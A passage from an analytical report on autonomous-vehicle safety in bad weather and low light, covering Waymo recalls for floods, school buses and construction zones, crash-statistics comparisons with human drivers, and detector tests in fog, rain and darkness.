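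According to Waymo's filing, the defect was in how the car responded to floodwater, not in whether it detected it. On faster roads, the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a lane that may be impassable. By this account, the sensors had recorded the water and the software had flagged it as a possible barrier, but the car only reduced speed, which is a sensible response to a puddle but not to a flood. Electrek, however, concluded that the car's flood detection needed significant improvement.

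The car's perception was still incomplete, because "potentially" means that the software did not know how deep the water was. Cameras and lidar detect little beneath muddy water, and a small difference in depth can determine whether a car floats. A car floats once it displaces its own weight in water. A sealed car weighing 2,200 kg, with a floor 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, floats when its floor is about 27 cm below the surface. With 15 cm of ground clearance, that takes about 42 cm of water, and the tyres lose grip before then. Entering slowly reduces the splash and the impact but does not stop the car from floating.

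A planner does not need the exact depth to decide. Let *p* be the probability that the water is impassable, *L* the harm of driving in if it is, and *C* the cost of stopping if it is not. Stopping is the better choice when

pL > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(C + L)

If being swept away is 200 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever *p* exceeds about 0.5%. Slowing down first is useful because it gives the sensors time to collect more data, but the car must stop if the doubt remains.

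It is unclear why the defect affected only "higher speed" roads. A stop in a fast lane can cause a rear-end crash, so Waymo may have given *C* a larger value on those roads. Waymo did not say how far away the car was when it detected the water. Braking from 40 mph at 7 metres per second squared takes about 23 m, so a car that first detected a flood at 15 m could have slowed down but not stopped in time. But late detection would be a different defect from the one Waymo reported, so it is not the most likely explanation.

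Waymo restricted its service the same day by changing what the filing calls the "approved scope of operation", in effect the operational design domain. Weather controls stopped cars from driving when flooding was more likely on fast roads, and map changes kept them away from places where it was more likely. All 3,791 vehicles received these limits on 20 April, and Waymo's safety board decided on a recall four days later. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) credits federal regulators with identifying the flaw, but the filing's chronology starts with Waymo's own review.

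These limits make a car less likely to encounter a flooded road, but they do not change what the software does if the car reaches one. A blocked drain or sudden storm can flood a road that is marked as safe on the map. On 11 May 2026, NHTSA replied in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that Waymo had not supplied a remedy and had to file an amended report describing one.

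Waymo suspended service in San Antonio for weeks, its longest shutdown up to then. By 13 May its cars were back on the road there but not carrying passengers. The filing describes only one flood incident in the city, on 20 April. Electrek counts two within two weeks, and Hawkins (2026), in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles*, counts three publicly reported ones by November.

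More Waymo cars got stuck during a storm in San Francisco on 18 November 2026. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), a register compiled from press reports, lists one car that blocked traffic at the flooded junction of Oak and Cole Streets and another that was disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street. Waymo said it had followed the storm in advance and reduced its fleet, but it did not pause service until about 11 a.m. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) describes several robotaxis causing traffic jams.

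These incidents do not show that the April defect recurred. A car that stops at the edge of a flood and blocks a junction may hold up an ambulance, but it has responded more safely than one that drives in. The disabled car is more worrying, but the reports do not make clear whether it detected the water before entering it. The recall may also not cover city streets, since Waymo never defined "higher speed". The storm does show that limits based on forecasts can come too late.

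Waymo acted earlier for the next storm. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the company paused its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November because of forecasts of heavy rain and unusually high tides. The city had also asked residents to avoid nonessential travel.

As of 5 December 2026, more than seven months after the car entered the water, there was no public sign of a final remedy. On 10 November, Hawkins described the fix as still in progress. Electrek had compared a recall of a company-owned fleet to a bug fix that reaches every vehicle at once, leaving none unpatched for months, but that speed applies only once Waymo has developed the fix.

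### School buses, closed lanes and a hidden police officer

Other Waymo recalls involve situations covered in basic driver training. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drove on before the bus had finished its stop. The sensors had recorded the bus, and the software had at first responded correctly.

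The company traced the mistake to an interaction between two features. Its cars had long been designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do, and the new method sometimes wrongly classified the waiting car as blocking the bus. The car then moved off to let the bus through. The software had identified the bus correctly, but an error in predicting what its driver intended to do led to the wrong response.

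Waymo fixed the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. It reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions. But in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, and most of the violations had come after Waymo said the fix was in place, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). If these later violations took the same form as the earlier ones, the explanation in Waymo's filing was wrong or incomplete. If they took a different form, such as cars that never stopped, the explanation could be right but cover only part of the problem.

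Waymo cars also drove into freeway construction zones in 13 recorded cases between 11 April and 18 May 2026. Six were in Phoenix, five of them on one day, when cars drove past ramp closure signs that they had not recognised. The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area, all on one day, when cars drove between the cones that closed off a lane.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo attributed its cars' entries into Bay Area construction zones to giving too much priority to other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The remedy addressed both the wrong response and the recognition failure. It improved recognition of construction zones, raised their priority and made a car slow down when it might be inside one. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

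*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the new recall documents that cars then drove into closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and three times on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, and Waymo halted freeway trips nationwide. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles and has no software remedy yet. Waymo described the circumstances as unusual, which is hard to reconcile with 24 recorded entries in about seven months.

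The second November recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal reports that the Waymo car had followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Most likely, the software stopped applying the instruction when it could no longer detect the officer. Cruise's robotaxi had made nearly the opposite mistake when it gave more weight to a hidden part of the bus than to the visible part. Software has to retain information about what its sensors can no longer detect, as the relabelling in Tempe also showed, but it must also discard that information when new evidence contradicts it. Waymo completed the update on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

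### Which objects were really unfamiliar

Few of these objects are rare. For each case, the table lists how common the object was, what was unusual about the scene, and the failure that best fits the public evidence.

| Case | How common the object is | What the system handled badly | Most likely failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Williston and Delray Beach trailers | Very common | A side view across the lane | Misread object |
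| Autopilot at emergency scenes | Common | Stopped vehicles among bright lights | Misread object or wrong response |
| BlueCruise and stationary cars | Common | A stopped car on a fast road at night | Wrong response, possibly with a lost signal |
| Cruise and the bus | Common in cities | A hidden front section | Misread motion |
| Towed pickup | Rare arrangement | A vehicle not moving the way it points | Misread motion |
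| Utility pole | Very common | A pole level with the road during a pullover | Wrong response or misread object |
| Gates and chains | Common | Thin or open barriers | Misread object, possibly with a lost signal |
| Flooded road | Occasional, but foreseeable | Water of unknown depth on a fast road | Wrong response |
| School bus | Very common | The bus's intentions | Wrong response after a wrong prediction |
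| Closed freeway lanes | Common | Closure signs and cones | Misread object, wrong response or both |
| Hidden police officer | Common | An instruction from someone out of view | Probably wrong response |

Only the towed pickup clearly fits the popular idea of a freak event. In most of the other cases, the software had a poor model of how a familiar object behaves, what it means or how much harm it can do. More training pictures of poles would not correct a low damage score for poles, though they would help a system that cannot recognise them. More pictures of stopped cars would not help a system that ignores stationary objects when the car is travelling above 62 mph.

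None of the filings lists unnoticed sensor degradation as the cause, but this is weak evidence that it was absent, because the forms have no field for sensor condition. The reports on the towed pickup, the flood, the school buses and the July construction-zone recall give no answer in the cause field, where the towed-pickup report has only "NR". The school-bus filing explains the cause in the defect description instead.

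The vehicle counts can also be misleading. Waymo's recalls grew from 444 vehicles to 4,488 in under three years mainly because the fleet grew, and each recall covers nearly every driverless car with the affected software. In several filings, the estimated share of those vehicles with the defect is 100%. That is accurate because they share the software, but it doesn't measure how often the defect causes trouble. The recall form has no field for the floods, closed lanes or school buses that the cars handled safely.

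## Crash statistics: whether automated vehicles do worse in poor light and weather

Investigations like those in Tempe and San Antonio can show how a system failed, but not how often such failures happen or whether human drivers would have done better. Researchers could answer both questions with pooled crash records that included the conditions of each crash and the miles driven in those conditions. Public records rarely include either for glare, fog or dust. They do allow a rough comparison with human drivers on wet roads and in darkness, which favours the one driverless fleet with published mileage.

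### The dawn and dusk result

Much of the concern about low light comes from Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*. They collected records of 1,099 crashes involving vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS), 1,001 involving vehicles with driver assistance and about 35,000 involving human-driven vehicles. For their main analysis, they matched each of 548 ADS crashes, all in California, with five crashes of human-driven vehicles at the same or a similar location and on the same type of road, and controlled for day of the week and time of day. They then used a regression to estimate which features were more common in the ADS crashes.

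| Feature of the crash | Odds ratio, ADS against human | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dawn or dusk | 5.25 | 2.55 to 10.79 |
| Vehicle turning | 1.99 | 1.42 to 2.78 |
| Rain | 0.34 | 0.20 to 0.58 |

The study compares crashes with other crashes, not with safe trips, so it can show the mix of conditions in which each group crashed but not how often crashes happened. The abstract nevertheless presents the first figure as a frequency, with ADS crashes happening 5.25 times as often as human ones at dawn or dusk. Suppose that over the same miles people have 95 crashes in daylight and 5 at dusk, while an ADS fleet has 19 and 5. The fleet is as safe as people at dusk and five times as safe in daylight, yet its odds ratio for dusk is (5/19) ÷ (5/95), or 5. Similarly, the low figure for rain doesn't show that ADS vehicles were safer in rain, because they may have driven in it less.

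The dusk estimate also rests on few crashes. Only 3.5% of the automated vehicles' 548 crashes, or about 19, happened at dawn or dusk. The share for human-driven vehicles was higher, at 4.9%, so the result appears only after matching and adjustment. Crashes matched by time of day differ little in light, except between seasons or because companies and police record it differently. The regression also adjusts for crash type and injury severity, which poor light can itself affect.

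In the raw figures, rain was present in 11% of automated vehicles' crashes and 5% of human-driven vehicles' crashes, but the automated figure combines supervised driver assistance with driverless systems (ADS). The share was 13.65 percentage points higher for driver assistance than for ADS, which implies roughly 18% and 4.5%. Driver assistance, which people use in their own cars, on highways and in all weather, therefore accounts for the whole excess.

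Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that sensors adapt too slowly to changing light, but their data contain no sensor records to test this. The other driver's eyesight may matter as much. In 79% of rear-end crashes between an ADS vehicle and a human-driven one, the human-driven vehicle was behind. Dawn or dusk is also not the same as glare, because it includes twilight, when the sun is below the horizon, and a crash report may class a low sun as daylight.

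The study covers early systems. Waymo had driven less than a million miles without a human driver by the end of 2022, compared with the 271.3 million it reports through June 2026.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, covers the turning result but not the dusk result, since lighting is used only as a control. Jang used a language model to sort federal crash reports into the crash types used in a national sample of police reports. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. This seems to contradict the 2024 study, but Jang does not consider the two findings directly comparable, because the earlier study matched crashes by conditions and did not separate this kind of turn from others. A rougher check without the language model gave a smaller difference, which disappeared under one weighting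 of the human data.

### Why crash counts need miles

Most reported crashes happen in good conditions. In *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), 81% of 1,477 ADS crashes occurred in clear weather and 62% in daylight. *SAVeD* (2025), a collection of social-media videos of crashes and near misses with driver assistance, shows the same pattern. This could mean that automation copes well with bad weather, or that most driving is in good weather.

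Two hypothetical fleets each drive 10 million miles. Fleet A drives in all weather, and Fleet B parks its cars when a storm is forecast.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miles in clear weather | 9 million | 9.9 million |
| Crashes in clear weather | 9 | 10 |
| Miles in heavy rain | 1 million | 0.1 million |
| Crashes in heavy rain | 3 | 1 |
| Share of crashes in heavy rain | 25% | 9% |
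| Crashes per million miles in heavy rain | 3 | 10 |

Fleet B has fewer crashes in heavy rain than Fleet A, a smaller share of its crashes happen in heavy rain, and its overall crash rate is slightly lower. But per mile driven in heavy rain, it is more than three times as likely to crash. Real fleets also park in storms, as Waymo did in the Bay Area in November 2026. Parking is a sensible precaution, but it leaves no data on how the cars would have performed.

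Small numbers can also make comparisons unreliable. *Applying MambaAttention, TabPFN, and TabTransformers to Classify SAE Automation Levels in Crashes* (2025) sorts about 4,650 crashes by level of automation, and only 26 of them happened in fog. The most automated group has the highest share of crashes in fog, 1.3%, but that is two crashes out of 156.

Pattern-mining software can also turn gaps in the records into apparent findings. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) finds that wet surfaces were 6.6 times as common in driver-assistance crashes on otherwise normal roads as in the comparison records. But daylight was also 4.5 times as common in a nearly identical group, where 79% of reports listed it. That implies that only about 18% of the comparison records list daylight, so the software may have picked out the reports with these fields filled in.

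### Driverless fleets overall, in the wet and in the dark

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the narrative of each reported crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. The human rate was 4.06 per million, so Waymo's was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Waymo's rate ranged from 76% below the human rate in Phoenix to slightly above it in Austin, where Waymo had only two crashes.

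Waymo reports that, through June 2026, its rate of injury crashes was 82% below the human benchmark and its rate of serious-injury crashes was 95% below. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers.

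None of these sources gives crash rates by weather or light. Waymo adjusts its benchmark for the areas where its cars drive, and argues that using the same locations implicitly accounts for many driving conditions. This accounts for the local climate, but not for storms in which people drive and the robotaxis stay parked. Waymo says it can't adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

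However, Waymo's parking its cars in storms can't explain the overall result. About 5% of the human drivers' crashes in the IIHS data happened on wet roads. Removing all of those crashes while keeping the miles driven would reduce Waymo's advantage only from 68% to 67%.

Teoh and colleagues list road surface and lighting for each group's crashes, but warn that the shares don't measure risk without mileage for each condition. Combining these shares with total mileage still gives a useful bound. The second column below shows how many crashes human drivers would have had in each condition if they had driven Waymo's 50 million miles in their usual mix of conditions. The last column gives the point at which Waymo and human drivers would be equally safe.

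| Condition | Expected human crashes | Waymo crashes | Equal risk if Waymo's share of miles in the condition was |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wet road | 10 | 2 | 20% of the human share |
| Dark | 54 | 26 | 48% of the human share |
| Light, including dawn and dusk | 144 | 38 | 26% of the human share |

The firmest result is that Waymo is probably safer than human drivers in the dark. It would be no safer only if the share of its miles driven in the dark were less than half the human share, which is unlikely for a taxi service that follows demand. Its advantage looks smaller in the dark than in daylight, but that could be because Waymo does a larger share of its driving at night than people do. If people drive 25% of their miles in the dark, Waymo would have to drive about 38% of its miles in the dark for its advantage to be the same day and night.

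The wet-road result is much weaker. A fleet that averaged six wet-road crashes over this distance would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, and Waymo may have avoided the worst rain. The human and Waymo miles are also split differently among the cities, which affects all three rows. Because the study counts dawn and dusk as light, it can't test the 5.25 figure.

Most of these crashes are also weak evidence about Waymo's perception. Teoh and colleagues judged that the automated vehicle was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 23 of 159 police-reportable crashes across all companies. A breakdown by weather would therefore mostly reflect how well other drivers saw the automated vehicle. Researchers studying perception would need to isolate the crashes that the automation helped cause, and 23 is too few to divide by weather.

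### People in the same rain, fog and glare

A fair test compares automation with people in the same conditions, but the data on human drivers are incomplete too. For rain, they lack the share of miles that people drive on wet roads. If that share were 3%, the 5% of crashes that happen on wet roads would mean that people crash about 1.7 times as often per mile in the wet as in the dry. If it were 5%, the two rates would be equal. Studies of crash severity don't fill this gap because they don't measure how often crashes happen. *The Weather Paradox* (2026), for example, concludes that precipitation doesn't predict how severe US crashes are.

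The physics of fog gives a partial baseline for comparing automated vehicles with human drivers. Fog reduces contrast by the same fraction for a driver's eye as for a camera, so a camera-only system has no built-in advantage over its driver, but radar does. Abdel-Aty and Ding put human vision in fog or rain at about 10 m and radar's range at more than 150 m. However, the 10 m figure fits only extremely thick fog, and radar can lose targets in very heavy rain, as it nearly did at Cardington.

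Fog crashes are so rare that even a large fleet's record may not show whether automated vehicles do worse than people in fog. If 0.56% of human crashes happen in fog, as in the set of 4,650, people would have about six police-reported fog crashes in 271 million miles at the IIHS rate. San Francisco is foggier than most places, so the real number may be higher, but a fleet could still be twice as dangerous as people in fog without the statistics clearly showing it.

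Neither IIHS nor Waymo gives a glare crash rate for human drivers. Sun glare causes some human crashes, including the one that preceded the Tesla collision at Rimrock. But nobody can tell from crash records whether people or automated vehicles cope better with glare without knowing how many miles each drives into a low sun.

### What the federal reports leave out

US crash statistics for automation depend mainly on the Standing General Order (SGO), whose reporting thresholds differ by system and have changed over time. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact involving an ADS vehicle. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* now requires reports of minor ADS crashes only if damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if the ADS vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. A fall in reports after that date may reflect the new rule rather than safer driving. Police data,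 by contrast, undercount human crashes, around half of which go unreported, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) estimates.

Driver-assistance crashes are harder to count. A manufacturer whose cars automatically transmit crash data learns of many more crashes than one that relies on owners' complaints, so its cars can appear to crash more often even when they don't. NHTSA also says that companies have sometimes reported a driver-assistance system as an automated driving system (ADS), or the reverse.

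Companies record driverless cars differently in the crash data. When nobody is at the wheel, Waymo enters "none" as the operator type, while Cruise entered a remote operator. When Jang counted only the "none" entries for 2021 to 2024, 455 of the 456 crashes were Waymo's. A researcher who used only those entries could mistake results about Waymo for results about driverless cars in general.

Crash reports contain little information about conditions. NHTSA warns that a first report may lack basic facts such as the road surface, and companies don't have to investigate further to find them. Jang could check the language model's reading of the lighting against a coded field in only 40% of reports. The free-text narratives often omit important facts too. In Jang's sample, 18% of the crashes with an air bag deployment had narratives that never mentioned it, so a narrative that doesn't mention glare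 is poor evidence that there was none.

Companies can also withhold the narrative, the software version and whether the car was within its operational design domain, by claiming they are confidential business information. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, found that Tesla files about 85% of all driver-assistance reports and redacts the narrative in 99.9% of its own. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. Outsiders therefore can't search most driver-assistance reports for words such as "glare" or "fog", and know of Tesla's nine reduced-visibility crashes only because NHTSA identified them. Teoh and colleagues found that companies had also removed some text from nearly all the ADS narratives and had redacted a few completely.

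Companies have a plausible commercial reason to keep some of this confidential. Competitors could use a software version linked to a detailed crash account to learn which release had which weakness. That reason hardly applies to a statement that the sun was low, and NHTSA tells companies to keep their confidentiality claims "narrowly tailored". The agency must still protect information that a company properly claims as confidential until NHTSA's chief counsel rules on the claim.

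In May 2026 NHTSA declined to add fleet mileage or more detail on conditions to the order. It told critics that the order is not a tool for "apples-to-apples" comparisons and that investigators can request mileage when they need it. That is reasonable for finding defects, but outside researchers must rely on the mileage companies choose to publish, and so far only Waymo publishes enough to calculate a driverless crash rate.

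## Controlled experiments: weather datasets, track tests and altered sensor data

Crash records can't separate the effect of fog or darkness from everything else that differs between two trips. Experimenters can isolate it better by keeping the road and traffic the same and changing only what the sensors receive. Most run perception software on recorded images, which is cheap and repeatable. A few test a car on a track or a street, where each mistake changes what the car perceives next. These tests, which engineers call closed-loop, often give different results from tests on recordings.

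### Real weather on recorded images

The Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences (ACDC) pairs street images taken in fog, rain or snow or at night with clear views of the same places. The traffic differs within each pair because the images were taken on different visits. Real bad-weather datasets also tend to be small. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) mentions a fog test set of only 101 images.

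In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from another dataset, BDD100K, then tested them on 3,134 ACDC images without further training. They scored each detector by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real objects the detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. The table gives each detector's clear-day score and the percentage of that score lost in each condition.

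| Detector | Clear-day score | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.67 | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 0.28 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

The night figures overstate the loss for a typical object. The score gives cars, buses, trucks and people equal weight, although the night images contain 2,000 cars and only 22 trucks. YOLO11m lost 91% of its score on trucks but 22% on cars. Weighting each class by its number of objects at night would put the detector's overall loss at about 26% instead of 54%.

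The fog figures probably understate the loss. All five detectors scored about 9% to 13% lower on people in fog, but this was offset by higher scores on buses, and the fog images contain only 23 buses. The clear images also show different roads from the ACDC images, so the comparison mixes the effects of weather and place. ACDC's own clear views would have been a better baseline.

The number of people a detector misses is the more important result for a driver or a pedestrian. YOLO11m found 55% of the people in the clear images and 36% at night. About three-quarters of its "person" detections were correct in both, so nearly all of the loss came from missed people rather than false alarms. Average precision does not show this difference because, as *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* points out, it combines results across many score thresholds, whereas a car has to use one.

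Confidence scores don't reveal the misses either. Mahin and colleagues found that the three YOLO detectors' confidence closely matched their accuracy in all conditions, with an average error below three percentage points. But a detector gives scores only to the objects it reports, so a pedestrian it misses has no score.

These detectors were trained only on data from clear days, whereas a carmaker would normally include data from bad weather. The drops in performance show how badly a detector can do outside its training conditions, but they are a poor estimate of how production cars perform.

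### Fog and darkness together

Real weather doesn't vary in even steps of severity, so researchers also edit clear images to simulate it. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes two ways of adding fog. General benchmarks apply an image filter that resembles fog. Driving researchers more often estimate the distance to each part of the scene and fade distant objects more than near ones, using the formula for how real fog reduces contrast. Researchers call any image degradation a corruption, whether natural or simulated, unless an attacker chose it.

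*Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used depth-based image edits to test combinations of conditions. The researchers added fog, low light, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground to all 7,481 labelled training images from KITTI, a German driving dataset. Each effect had nine levels, from none to full. Full fog corresponds to a visibility of about 50 m and half fog to about 100 m. Combining up to three effects at a time gave 4,201 settings, all with the same vehicles in the same places.

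They scored each detector by

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of vehicles it found, FP the number of false detections and FN the number of vehicles it missed. A detector passed at a setting if its F1 was at least 0.65. The line between the settings where it passes and those where it fails is its capability boundary.

| Detector | F1 in clear images | Settings passed, of 4,201 | F1 in half fog and full low light |
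| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 3,007 | 0.643 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 2,266 | 0.663 |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 489 | 0.667 |

The detectors rank in the opposite order in the last column from the first. The best detector in clear weather was the only one to fail in that mixture of fog and darkness, though by a small margin. A developer who chose a detector by its clear-day score could therefore pick the wrong one for a foggy night.

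At least one detector passed while another failed at 62.5% of the settings. Much of that disagreement comes from the pass mark of 0.65, which RT-DETR-L barely reached even in clear images, so it failed in almost any weather. YOLO11s and Faster R-CNN disagreed at 797 settings (19%), which is a fairer measure of how much the boundary between passing and failing differs between detectors of similar quality.

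Mild effects can also combine to cause a failure. In one KITTI frame, YOLO11s passed with either fog or low light at a quarter of its full level. With both, it found only one of the four vehicles, and its F1 fell to 0.40. It found two of the four in the frames immediately before and after. A test that varies one condition at a time would miss this failure.

Testing every combination of settings for three effects takes 729 runs per detector. Li and colleagues reduced this to about 69 on average with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts scores at untested settings from the scores at similar ones and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. After each run, their software chose the setting it expected to most reduce uncertainty about which others would pass. Each detector needed its own measurements. When the researchers used one detector's boundary between passing and failing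 settings to predict whether another would pass, 34.5% of the predictions were wrong, compared with about 1% when they used the detector's own boundary.

The researchers also predicted boundaries for new frames from a drive they had already tested. Using only a clear image of each new frame, they judged 78% of the weather settings correctly, and four test runs per frame raised this to 82%. They haven't shown that a boundary learned from edited images holds in natural weather on a new road.

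### Judging what the sensors can show

Some developers now use vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, to interpret a scene or plan a route. In bad weather, such a model needs to identify which parts of its input are reliable. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains about 13,000 multiple-choice questions on real scenes that include fog, rain, sleet and snow. The tested models received a camera image and overhead plots of the lidar and radar data. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three general models.

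| Question | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-VL-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How well does this sensor show the object? | 44 | 54 | 34 |
| Which sensor shows it best? | 19 | 28 | 44 |
| Where is the main risk? | 53 | 68 | 60 |
| Is this path safe? | 54 | 72 | 79 |
| What should the car do when visibility is poor? | 92 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

The models nearly always chose a cautious action but were much worse at identifying the danger. A car that slows down for every doubtful scene is safe in one sense, but it can't distinguish a harmless patch of mist from one that hides a stopped truck. The high scores in the last row may also be easy to get, since always picking the most cautious answer would probably score well.

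Yan and colleagues attribute the poor results to bad weather, but their breakdown only partly supports this. When asked how well a sensor shows an object, seven of its 11 off-the-shelf models scored higher in at least one kind of bad weather than in normal weather. GPT-5 did best in sleet and Gemini in fog. These models seem to read sensor data poorly in any weather, perhaps because their training data included few lidar and radar plots.

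The comparison between models is also uneven. The researchers used Qwen3-VL-32B to help write the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro to refine them, which may have favoured both models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are no longer their makers' latest models. Yan and colleagues also trained a small model on similar questions, and its score on path safety rose from 52% to 98% after training on normal weather alone. A jump that large may mean the model learned the pattern of the questions. The researchers say a good score doesn't amount to good driving in a closed loop.

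### A stop sign in fog and at dusk

A detector may find an object too late for the car to stop. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested this at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. In a simulator, a car approached a stop sign at 30 mph while five detectors each output a confidence score for the sign. The researchers required the average score to reach 0.75 before the car was about 26 m away, the distance it needs to stop on a dry road. They also measured disagreement among the detectors as the standard deviation of the five scores.

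The tests covered 972 scenarios with different weather and obstructions, then 1,056 harsher ones. Fog and a low sun did the most harm of the weather conditions, but obstructions could be worse. In clear weather, when a parked ambulance partly hid the sign, average confidence was near zero at 26 m and reached 0.75 only at about 13 m. In rain at night, with the same ambulance, confidence rose to 0.68, fell to 0.55 as the car came closer, and then recovered. A car that had begun to brake might have released the brakes when confidence fell.

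In this study, "low sun" mostly means darkness. The lowest setting in the first set of scenarios put the sun 10 degrees below the horizon, when a real sun would already have set. Even the scenario that the researchers describe as intense glare used that angle, with the sun straight ahead. The study is therefore good evidence about dusk and night but weak evidence about glare.

The test is also too lenient in rain. The researchers' formula gives a stopping distance of about 51 m on wet asphalt at this speed, but they used the dry-road figure of 26 m in every scenario. Some detections early enough to pass the test would have been too late on a wet road.

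Two drives in a real car support the results on obstructions but did not test fog or glare. In both, a human drove toward the sign while a person stood in front of it. At 10 mph, average confidence passed 0.75 at 28 m, fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 m and recovered by 7 m, just before the car reached its stopping distance of 6 m. At 25 mph, all five detectors missed the sign at the stopping distance of 19 m, and average confidence reached 0.75 only at about 13 m.

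The second drive also shows a weakness in using disagreement among detectors as a warning. At 19 m, the five detectors agreed almost perfectly because none of them had detected the sign. All five were trained on the same general image collection, which may make shared mistakes more likely.

### Production cars on a test track

Track tests measure the whole car, including its brakes, and anyone who can buy the car can test it. The best-known tests in simulated rain are now dated. In 2021 AAA, the US motoring organisation, sprayed water onto the windscreens of four 2020-model cars. Their automatic emergency braking failed to prevent a collision with a stopped car in 17% of runs at 25 mph and in 33% at 35 mph. With lane-keeping on, the cars left their lane in 69% of runs. A 2019 AAA test found pedestrian detection ineffective at night.

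In a smaller test published in January 2025, IIHS drove three cars towards an adult dummy in the dark at 25 mph. A Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 hit it in more than 80% of runs, while a Subaru Forester hit it only once. IIHS varied the dummy's clothing and concluded that reflective strips, which help drivers notice a person, can make that person harder for some systems to detect. Reflecting more light doesn't help detection if it makes an object look unfamiliar to the software.

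AAA's method reproduces water on the glass but not the rain between the car and the obstacle. At Cardington, water on the glass degraded the camera's performance as much as heavy rain in the air did. Larger facilities reproduce falling rain with overhead nozzles, but its intensity can differ from the setting on the control panel. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that calibration measured 31 mm per hour at a setting of 50 at the German CARISSMA site, and 139 mm per hour at a setting of 175 at the French PAVIN site.

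The rain also varies from place to place. Xia and colleagues measured it at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 m. Even the two test paths they judged best differed, with rain equivalent to natural rainfall of 11.5 and 8.3 mm per hour. They recommend describing a test by the rain along the sensor's path, with an uncertainty estimate and a score for how closely the drops match real ones in size and speed.

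A change in test equipment can look like a change in sensor performance. In one chamber test, a lidar recorded fewer points on its target as the rain grew heavier, but the number rose again at 120 mm per hour. The testers attributed the rise to a different arrangement of nozzles, which had changed the drops.

### Altered sensor data on a real street

Lambertenghi and colleagues, from the Technical University of Munich and the research institute fortiss, altered the sensor data inside a moving car. They collected 72 corruptions from earlier research, 41 for cameras and 31 for lidar. Some imitate weather, such as snow, fog and sun glare. Others imitate sensor faults or change the data in ways that weather would not, such as drawing zigzag lines across the image.

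The car was a Volkswagen Passat with two separate driving systems. One was an end-to-end neural network, based on a 2016 design called DAVE-2, that steered from camera images. The researchers had trained it on 292,000 images from 150 drives. The other system used lidar. It removed the ground from the data, grouped the remaining points into objects, drew a box around each and planned a path between them.

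Each corruption went through up to three stages:

- On recordings, the researchers altered 128 seconds of data from one drive and compared each system's output with its output on the original data.
- On the car's own computers, they measured how long each alteration took. A camera alteration had to finish within 33 milliseconds and a lidar alteration within 200.
- On the road, they altered the live data while the system drove at 20 km/h. They began with the strongest setting and reduced it until the car completed the route.

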